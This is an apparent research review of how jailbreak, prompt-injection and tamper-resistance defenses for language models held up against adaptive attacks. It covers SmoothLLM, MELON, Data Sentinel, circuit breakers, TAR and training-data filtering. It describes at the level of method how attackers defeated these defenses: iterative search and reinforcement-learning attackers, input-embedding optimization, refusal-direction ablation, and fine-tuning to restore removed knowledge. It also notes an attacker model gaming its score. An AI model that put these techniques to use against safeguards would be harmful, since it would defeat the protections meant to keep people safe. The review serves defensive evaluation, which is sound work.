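GCG had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations across two models. The ten-token version of the perplexity filter caught every text GCG produced, and the simple version missed 1% on one of five models. Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which GCG optimized for low perplexity as well as compliance. With enough weight on perplexity, its texts nearly always passed the simple filter, but they then worked about as well as sending the request with no attack. The researchers concluded that the filter held against the search methods of the time, but left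 open whether better methods would beat it. They did not think it was usable alone, because it flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

Attackers could get past perplexity filters without a better search method by having a language model write the attack in ordinary sentences, as PAIR does. Such a filter had stopped few of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by the same rule and tested four attacks that use language models to write their prompts, with ten queries per request. The success rates were 57%, 76%, 45% and 86%, with or without the filter. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google similarly found that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish and poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter still works against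 gibberish, as it did in 2023, and Andriushchenko and colleagues expected it to stop the added texts that their own search had found.

SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), relies on GCG's attack texts being fragile to small character changes. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs them all and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Robey and colleagues also designed an adaptive version of GCG that attacked an approximation of SmoothLLM, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG.

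They derived a formula for the protection. If each altered copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that SmoothLLM blocks the attack with N copies is

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote blocks 99.4% of attempts. With α = 0.3, it blocks only 15%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. The vote therefore amplifies whatever effect the typos have. They destroy a GCG text, but a readable request usually keeps its meaning, and SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. (On GPT-3.5 it cut the rate by a factor of 29.) Across those three models and Llama 2, it reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

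The researchers in these studies did not break SmoothLLM as thoroughly as they broke R2D2. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their existing attack on Llama 2 7B Chat failed once SmoothLLM protected the model. They said breaking the defense would take a new adaptive attack, but they did not develop one, partly because they considered the defense impractical, since it multiplies the running cost more than tenfold.

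### Budget curves for newer models

By 2026, researchers were reporting success rates at several budgets instead of one. Tan and colleagues introduced an attack in which one model writes prompts and another scores each reply for relevance, detail and completeness, which gives the attacker more information after a failure than a single score would. The attacker sees only the target's text. On 100 requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the attack succeeded 14% of the time with 5 queries per request, 19% with 10 and 31% with 40. Its average success rate on five open models was 84.4% with 10 queries and 86.8% with 40.

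At a budget of ten queries, refusal rates can now differ widely between models. A recent release date doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate, since attacks limited to ten queries succeeded 66% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% on GPT-4.1 mini. It is harder to say how much Claude has improved. PAIR succeeded 2% of the time on Claude Haiku 5.5 with ten queries, but HarmBench had recorded the same rate for PAIR on Claude 2, which another method broke easily. As with the older models, testers who use a company's interface can't separate the model's own refusals from the effects of any filters around it.

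The success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 was still rising when the test ended at 40 queries. The curve's three points happen to fit the power law from Best-of-N jailbreaking, with b at about 0.25. If that trend continued, the attack would achieve about half of its goals with 400 queries. This estimate is rough. The 31% success rate at 40 queries comes from 100 requests, so it is uncertain by about nine points either way, and this attack, unlike Best-of-N, adapts to its failed attempts.

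The model that Tan and colleagues used to write the prompts, Mixtral, dates from 2023 and was also weak by 2026 standards. When they replaced it with the older Vicuna in attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32% and their own attack's fell from 86% to 78%. A stronger attacker model might well have raised the curve for Claude.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Its attack sends an invented conversation that leads up to the harmful request, then revises the conversation based on how harmful the last reply was, scored from 0 to 5. In each cell of the table, the first figure counts replies that scored at least 4, meaning nearly complete instructions, and the second counts only those that scored 5.

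| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% / 62% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% / 36% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% / 48% | 96% / 78% | 100% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 90% / 72% |

By the looser standard, ten attempts brought the attack success rate to its maximum on Qwen3 8B and nearly to its maximum on Llama 3.1 70B. By the stricter standard, the rate was not close to its maximum on either model, and Llama 3.1 70B looked more robust at ten attempts than gpt-oss-20B. The most resistant model, gpt-oss-120B, had refused every direct request, and human jailbreaks had worked on 8% of requests. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues write that attempts beyond 50 add little, but on this model attempts 51 to 100 raised the strict success rate from 46% to 72%. The judge was also gpt-oss-120B, and the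 paper reports no human check of its judgments, so the exact rates are less certain than the upward trend.

They then sent 40 unchanged attacks that had worked on gpt-oss-120B to closed commercial models. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the two Claude models this was a static test, as it had been when researchers carried GCG texts over to Claude 2. Neither team ran its search directly against a flagship model.

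## What happened when twelve published defenses met stronger attacks?

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve existing defenses against stronger attacks. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The title refers to the usual order, in which a developer releases a defense and attackers then study it and choose their method. The researchers argued that a test should not limit the attacker's computation, although their own automated search stopped at 800 queries per scenario.

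### Four kinds of attack

In all four attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising texts and revises them. The attacks differ in who or what writes the texts and in how much the attacker can see.

Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack GCG on only one defense, RPO. They followed the original method, with its usual 256,000 candidates per text.

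The reinforcement learning attack used a language model trained to write attacks, with high scores as the reward. This model had no safety training, and it received the part of the defense's paper that explained the method. In each session it made five attempts at a goal and received the target's reply and a score after each one. It had 32 sessions per goal, or 160 attempts, and training then adjusted it toward whatever had scored well. The scores used the probabilities that the target gave to certain words, so the attack required access to those probabilities as well as the target's replies.

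In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts with their results and wrote eight new ones per round. Another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The attack ran once per scenario, with a limit of 800 queries, or about 100 rounds. When the defense was a detector, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, against the search and the human attackers, who were the participants in the prize contest. They tested the other four against the reinforcement learning attack on other benchmarks.

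### Results by type of defense

The table covers the eight AgentDojo defenses. Each cell gives the success rate of the benchmark's fixed template, then that of the search attack. MetaSecAlign is itself a modified Llama 3.3 70B, so it has only one entry.

| Defense | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% → 100% | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
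| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% → 100% | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% → 96% | | |
| Protect AI | 31% → 94% | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | 35% → 99% | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 33% → 82% | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard | 1% → 61% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | 23% → 95% | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

**Prompting defenses.** Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. In static tests, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defenses on Llama and Gemini, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that using either defense is no better than using none. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, which doesn't quite fit that conclusion. With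 only 80 scenarios, each run once, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the drop is probably not due to chance.

RPO defends against jailbreaks by adding text optimized to make refusals more likely. The attacks on it succeeded on 96% to 98% of HarmBench requests.

Circuit Breakers, a training defense that changes a model's internal activations, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests under the reinforcement learning attack. MetaSecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for untrusted data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) had reported an attack success rate of 1.9% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%.

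Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker an easier task against StruQ, an older defense that separates instructions from data in the same way. The attacker tried to make the model output a particular term instead of answering an ordinary question, with no tools or harmful actions involved. The attack succeeded in every case they tried, but they also found that the attacker had learned to game the score by repeating the term many times. Repetition raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text, so that increase revealed nothing about StruQ.

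**Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained to recognize injected instructions, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. In AgentDojo, a static test would have been enough to show that most of these filters were weak. PromptGuard left the fixed template's success rate on Llama unchanged at 35%, and Model Armor lowered it by only two percentage points.

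Among the filters, PIGuard best fits the pattern of early promise and later failure. It reduced the template's success rate to 0% or 1% on every model, but the search then reached 71% on Gemini. PIGuard was still the most resistant filter, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay as resistant if it were tuned to block fewer harmless inputs.

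Data Sentinel and MELON each run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it, and Data Sentinel flags the text. An attacker has to write text that diverts the main model but still lets the detector repeat the key.

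Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and spotting spam. They told the model to do one, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. The model's accuracy on the attacker's task was above 80% in both directions, about the same as with no defense. Even a fully diverted model misclassifies some texts, so this figure is not the attack success rate. They report that the attack got past the defense every time.

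In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed running the agent twice. The extra run keeps the same emails or files but replaces the user's request with a neutral one. MELON raises an alarm if the agent attempts the same action in both runs, because that action presumably came from the files. Combined with an added prompt, the method had allowed 0.32% of attacks on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues had tested it with four existing attacks.

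To beat MELON, a text has to trigger the action only when the user's real request is present. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search found such texts in 76% of scenarios without information about the defense. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had the MELON paper and implementation. Even the fixed template succeeded 23% of the time on this model, well above the very low average Zhu and colleagues had reported, so the two teams' set-ups probably differed.

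### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. Participants typed a text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and learned immediately whether the attack had worked. Together they beat all 29 of the scenarios used to compare them with the automated search, which beat 69%.

The organizers did not tell participants which model they faced or whether it had a defense. The contest therefore tested the defenses against people who adapted to the agent's behavior but had not studied the defenses' designs.

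For five of the defenses, the organizers published the share of submissions that succeeded with and without the defense. MELON reduced that share from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, though participants still found 69 successful injections against it overall. PromptGuard appeared to help the attackers, as the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A filter that can only block text is unlikely to make an agent more obedient to attackers, so the increase more likely reflects who took part and how they played. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200. Participants had a reason to keep shortening texts that already worked, and each working version they submitted raised the share of successes. These shares are therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to break a defense for the first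 time.

### An earlier test of eight defenses

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar failures seven months earlier. It tested eight prompt injection defenses on 100 cases in which an agent reads a document containing hostile instructions. The defenses were three detectors, four changes to the input and one form of training. The agents ran on small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B.

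The attackers had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. For most defenses they used GCG or a variant of it, and each text took about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Without any defense or optimization, the hostile instructions had succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The defenses lowered these rates, in one case to 12% on Vicuna. After optimization, the attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defense on both agents. (Two of the input changes did not suit the Llama agent, so Zhan and colleagues tried those only on Vicuna.)

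One of the detectors Zhan and colleagues tested was the Protect AI classifier that Nasr and colleagues later attacked. It flagged 61% of the plain injections. When Zhan and colleagues optimized the injections to fool both the detector and the agent, it flagged 1% of them on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The attack was much weaker in AgentDojo. In a trial of 16 cases, it succeeded in nine with no defense, seven when the prompt warned the agent about injections, and five when a language model screened the text. Zhan and colleagues attributed this to AgentDojo's longer inputs, which make the optimization harder. Those inputs averaged 3,823 tokens, compared with 1,033 in their main benchmark.

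Later work supports the idea that GCG suits this setting poorly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with TAP on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. Against Qwen3 4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%, even though GCG could use the model's weights.

### How much did the budget matter?

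As in the test of GPT-5 Mini with no defense, the attackers got more attempts and feedback at the same time, and in some cases they also learned how the defense worked. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack to suit each defense, and they warn against comparing the resulting numbers across defenses. Their results refute the claims of near-zero risk, but don't show how much of the increase came from the extra attempts alone, because nobody gave a fixed or random attack the same 800 queries.

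Feedback seems to have mattered more than the number of queries. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. When it succeeded on Gemini or Llama, it needed a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense.

The attacks on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing a defense's design. Using the same kind of search on the same model, the attacker succeeded 76% of the time with feedback alone and 95% of the time when it also knew the design.

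Zhan and colleagues compared GCG texts optimized without any defense in mind with texts tailored to pass each defense. Against a perplexity filter on the Vicuna agent, the untailored texts succeeded in 24% of cases and the tailored texts in 76%. Against a defense that paraphrases incoming text, the rates on the Llama agent were 8% and 54%. The tailored attacks ran for more steps, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of a larger budget.

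A newer study from Google DeepMind comes closer to separating the two. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of an attacking model on each scenario. The copies worked in teams and shared notes and their best attempts. The researchers tried different attacking models and recorded success after 150 queries and at the 320-query limit. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

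| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

With 150 queries, the stronger attacking model more than doubled the success rate against both Flash models. Allowing that attacker 320 queries added another 21 to 25 percentage points on all three targets. A developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon with the weaker attacker and 150 queries would have recorded no successful attacks.

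The attackers could also learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it started each one without a record of earlier successes. It succeeded in 95% when it could add every successful strategy to a shared collection. A limit on queries per scenario does not account for what an attacker learned in earlier scenarios.

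These rates are not comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini. They also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and there is less reason for a model to resist these than a theft. They also could not rerun the older attacks on the new models, because most teams keep their attack code private to prevent misuse.

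The gap between static and adaptive test results varies with the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3 4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 11.5 points. Both gaps are much smaller than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which suggests that some adaptive attacks are more demanding than others.

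The high failure rate among the twelve is also not an estimate for all published defenses, because Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have been certain to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

The two jailbreak results depend on less reliable scoring than the AgentDojo results. AgentDojo checks whether the agent took the forbidden action. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacker's reward included the output of a harmfulness classifier, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can learn to fool such classifiers.

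### Replies from the defenses' developers

In a later version of their paper, MetaSecAlign's developers, Chen and colleagues, acknowledge that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and cite the search by Nasr and colleagues as an example. In their own test on a set of ordinary instructions, GCG had succeeded 47.1% of the time against MetaSecAlign. That was about half the 98.1% rate against the unmodified Llama model, but still far above the 1.9% from AgentDojo.

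Two of MetaSecAlign's developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, then helped test the method on a newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, in *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026). The paper used three levels of attack. A combination of six static attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, and a basic adaptive attack succeeded 5.5% of the time. PISmith, which trains a new attacking model against each target, succeeded on 94.0% of examples within ten attempts each, compared with 97.9% when there was no defense. A developer who stopped after the basic adaptive attack would have measured a lower attack success rate than the static test gave, and could still have said that the defense had passed an adaptive test.

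Peng and colleagues also proposed a replacement, SecOPD. MetaSecAlign learns from whole answers labeled as good or bad, even though an answer can address the user's request in one sentence and the attacker's in the next. SecOPD scores every word separately. During training, the defended model answers an input that contains an injection. The original model then receives the same input without the injection and rates how likely each word of that answer is. Words that only the injection could explain get low ratings, and training makes them less likely.

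PISmith trained a new attacker specifically against SecOPD and had a success rate of 9.0%, far lower than its rate against MetaSecAlign. But this result comes from SecOPD's own developers and covers only one kind of attack. On AgentDojo, Peng and colleagues report attack success rates of 4.7% against SecOPD and 5.5% against MetaSecAlign, using only the benchmark's fixed template. MetaSecAlign had passed the same kind of test before the search broke it.

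## Did defenses that change a model's internal representations last longer?

R2D2 failed because training against one kind of attack text did not prepare it for others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid this by training on harmful answers instead of attacks. They reasoned that a model has to represent harmful content in its activations to write it, whatever the prompt, so disrupting those activations should stop even attacks that the defense's developers have never seen. An attacker also has to keep control of the model throughout a long answer, which gives the defense many chances to interrupt.

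### How circuit breakers work

The training compares two copies of a model, the original, which stays fixed, and one that changes. It uses two sets of text. The first, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful answers, and on these the training minimizes

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)),

where r_old and r_new are the activations of the two copies at chosen layers. The cosine is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the new activations away from the direction in which the original model represented the harmful content. The model then tends to produce nonsense or a refusal instead of the answer.

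The second set, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, some additional refusals. Here the training minimizes the distance between the old and new activations, so that the model goes on behaving as before. At step t of T, the total loss is

α × [(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + (t/2T) × retain loss],

where α is a constant. Training starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both. It took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

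A model that already refuses well rarely enters the states that this training is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the user's request from the examples and kept only the harmful answer, so that the model learned to stop partway through such an answer even when nothing before it looked harmful.

The table covers some of the attacks and gives the share of HarmBench requests on which each succeeded. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. The input embedding attack needs white-box access and feeds the model optimized numbers in place of words.

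| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Input embedding | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

In the same tests, attacks on R2D2 succeeded 31.7% of the time on average. Circuit breakers also did little damage to the models' ordinary abilities, although the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The developers' strongest model, Cygnet, combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Only the input embedding attack succeeded on it, 7.9% of the time. On a Mistral model that also accepts images, a white-box attack of 1,000 steps per image succeeded on 14.3%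 of requests with circuit breakers and 91.0% without.

The attacks were varied, and some required more access than most real attackers would have. But they came from HarmBench and other earlier work, and Zou and colleagues did not design a new one to target circuit breakers. In their experiments, training on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, gave only partial protection against other categories. A developer who uses circuit breakers therefore does not need to anticipate every attack, but still has to collect examples of the harmful answers. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to conversations with a single user message.

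### A better white-box attack

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported 100% attack success against both models. They had doubted the input embedding results because an attacker who can set a model's input embeddings to any values should nearly always win, as had happened with other kinds of neural network. A success rate of 9.6% therefore suggested a weak attack.

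They made three changes without tuning any of them. The first two, a different optimization method and a more sensible starting point, raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral without increasing the attack budget. For the third, they sampled a reply after every five steps of the attack, up to 20 replies per request, and counted a request as broken if any reply was harmful. That brought both rates to 100%. On Llama 3, the better design added 42 percentage points and the additional replies added another 48. Few of the other re-evaluations separate the effects of attack design and budget so clearly.

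The judge does not seem to have inflated the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 randomly chosen replies from each model and found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, but other replies to the same request were harmful. Of 20 replies the judge had labeled safe, three were harmful.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler did not report how many steps each success took, so the results don't show whether circuit breakers slowed the attack. They recommended the attack mainly as a check on surprisingly good results, and called the access it requires unrealistic for a closed model, whose users can send only words. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access.

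### People against automated attacks

Later in 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* tested circuit breakers against attackers with much less access. Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that also does red teaming commercially, had people attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. The attackers could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three levels of randomness, but they could not see the model's internal states or write the start of its reply.

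Each attacker had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first attacker got only part of an answer, a second started over, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. At least six people worked on each defense, and most had tested several leading models before release. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, at HarmBench's default settings. All six sent a single message per attempt.

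| Defense | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' test) | | 70.4% |

The percentages are shares of 240 HarmBench requests. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to push it toward harmful output, and trains it to behave well anyway. DERTA extends refusal training to later points in an answer.

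The automated attacks gave the wrong ranking of the defenses as well as the wrong level of risk. Cygnet had resisted them better than plain circuit breakers did, but people broke it more often. The time people needed was also a poor guide to how often they succeeded, since successful attacks took an average of 16.5 minutes against Cygnet and 13.9 against circuit breakers.

About 92% of the successful conversations used more than one message, which suggests that limiting earlier tests to a single message had hidden much of the weakness. But the study did not include people limited to one message, or an automated attack that could hold a conversation, so it can't separate the effect of extra messages from that of human skill or time. Persistence may explain part of the result. Attackers named direct requests as their main tactic in 40 of the 124 successes against circuit breakers, although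 only 1.2% of plain requests had worked when Zou and colleagues sent each one once.

Li and colleagues warned against comparing the human and automated rates directly, because the human budget was measured in minutes and the automated one in steps. They released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material. The reinforcement learning attack that reached a 100% success rate on circuit breakers in 2025 contradicted what Zou and colleagues had claimed about single messages, but the human results did not.

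### Defenses against retraining

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker continues training the model on chosen examples. The attack budget is usually the number of training steps, each of which updates the weights using one batch of examples. Ordinary refusal training can fail after a few steps, so developers of open models have looked for ways to remove dangerous knowledge instead of relying on the model to refuse.

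RMU, the unlearning method from which circuit breakers developed, pushes a model's activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random direction. Researchers usually test such methods with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model that guesses at random would get about 25% of them right.

Li and colleagues turned 43 of the biology questions into open questions and tested them on a model trained with RMU. Six automated attacks together recovered 25.6% of the answers, and human attackers recovered 51.2%, all without retraining the model. The human attackers spent 240 hours, or about 11 hours for each of the 22 answers they recovered. They had no technical background in biosecurity, so specialists might have been faster.

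Fine-tuning removed RMU's protection much more reliably. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with their own method, TAR, on Llama 3 8B, using 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Defense | Biology score before attack | Average score after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
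| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning much as R2D2 trained against simulated GCG. It first scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Then, in each of 750 rounds, it simulates a 64-step attack and adjusts the original weights to reduce

λ × L(attack(θ)) + R(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack, and λ for a constant. L is low when the attacked model remains maximally unsure of the next word of a hazardous text, and R is low when the model before the attack keeps its ordinary abilities. The method therefore looks for weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress. The loss of general knowledge, more than 12 percentage points in the biology version, is a high price.

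The table comes from a revised version of the paper. In the first version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran each attack five times with the developers' code, changing only the random order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored over 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The reported failures were within the range of the five results, so they were genuine, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

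Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software error. Their test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in the model's defensive training. With the error corrected, TAR consistently resisted attacks of 500 steps but not 1,000, and they reduced their claim to "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues found two further weaknesses that a higher step count would not have revealed. First, the 1,000-step attack succeeded every time when they slightly changed its training settings. TAR seemed to work by making the first few updates so large that they damaged the model, and the new settings avoided this. Second, the researchers recovered much of the biology score by fine-tuning on material that was not about weapons, which means the knowledge was still in the model. A similar defense, RepNoise, largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

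An early version of TAR could be broken without fine-tuning. It scored near chance on the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues attributed this to hazardous text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The weakness disappeared after they retrained the model on cleaned data, but Qi and colleagues found that the new version responded badly to harmless biology questions.

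In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with TAR to protect its refusals. They did the same with SEAM, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. They then edited the weights to remove the internal direction that drives refusals. This attack needs white-box access but no training. They tried 96 configurations and counted the defense as broken on a request if any of them worked.

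On one list of harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 13% to 85% with no added defense, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Against SEAM, one random configuration succeeded on 4% of requests, 20 succeeded on 39%, and a single configuration that the attackers had picked using separate test requests succeeded on 58%. A developer who tried one configuration at random would have concluded that SEAM resisted the attack. TAR held up much better on this list, but the paper reports both 33% and 77% for the same attack on TAR using HarmBench requests, so its advantage there is unclear.

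### Filtering the training data

TAR and RMU are designed to suppress knowledge that a model has already acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the relevant text before training. They flagged documents that contained biology terms from a list, and in some versions a classifier then decided which of the flagged documents to remove. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

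The fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text over about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Earlier defenses had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models with circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if the hazardous knowledge was really missing from them.

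O'Brien and colleagues used ten times as many steps as the full 1,000-step attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues repeated, but only about 2.5 to 5 times as many examples, because the batches were smaller. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages per step, or about 160,000 in total, while the attacks on TAR used 32 or 64 examples per step, or 32,000 to 64,000 in total.

Filtering has a weakness that fine-tuning does not test. If the attacker puts a relevant document in the prompt, a filtered model can read the answer there. Circuit breakers helped to prevent this, and the two defenses together did better than either alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the documents, every combination of defenses failed. (An attacker who already has the right document may not gain much from the model.)

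Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model needs few specific facts to write an insult or try to comply with a harmful request. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also tests such models against attacks on prompts and internal representations. The models include SafeLM, a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. The paper argues that people who run a model themselves can often misuse it without changing its weights.

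The evidence for filtering biology knowledge comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filter. They tested small models that had no chatbot training, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They say that other attacks would probably recover more of the filtered knowledge.

### Did attacks become more expensive?

Most of these defenses made at least some attacks harder. Circuit breakers protected much better against GCG and PAIR than refusal training alone. They did not help against fine-tuning, at least in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 72.5% on the ordinary model. TAR lowered the rate modestly, to 63.9%.

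TAR did more to protect biology knowledge. In under 20 steps, a fine-tuning attack began to recover what an older unlearning method had suppressed, while TAR consistently held for 500. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that their own 10,000-step attack cost about $200.

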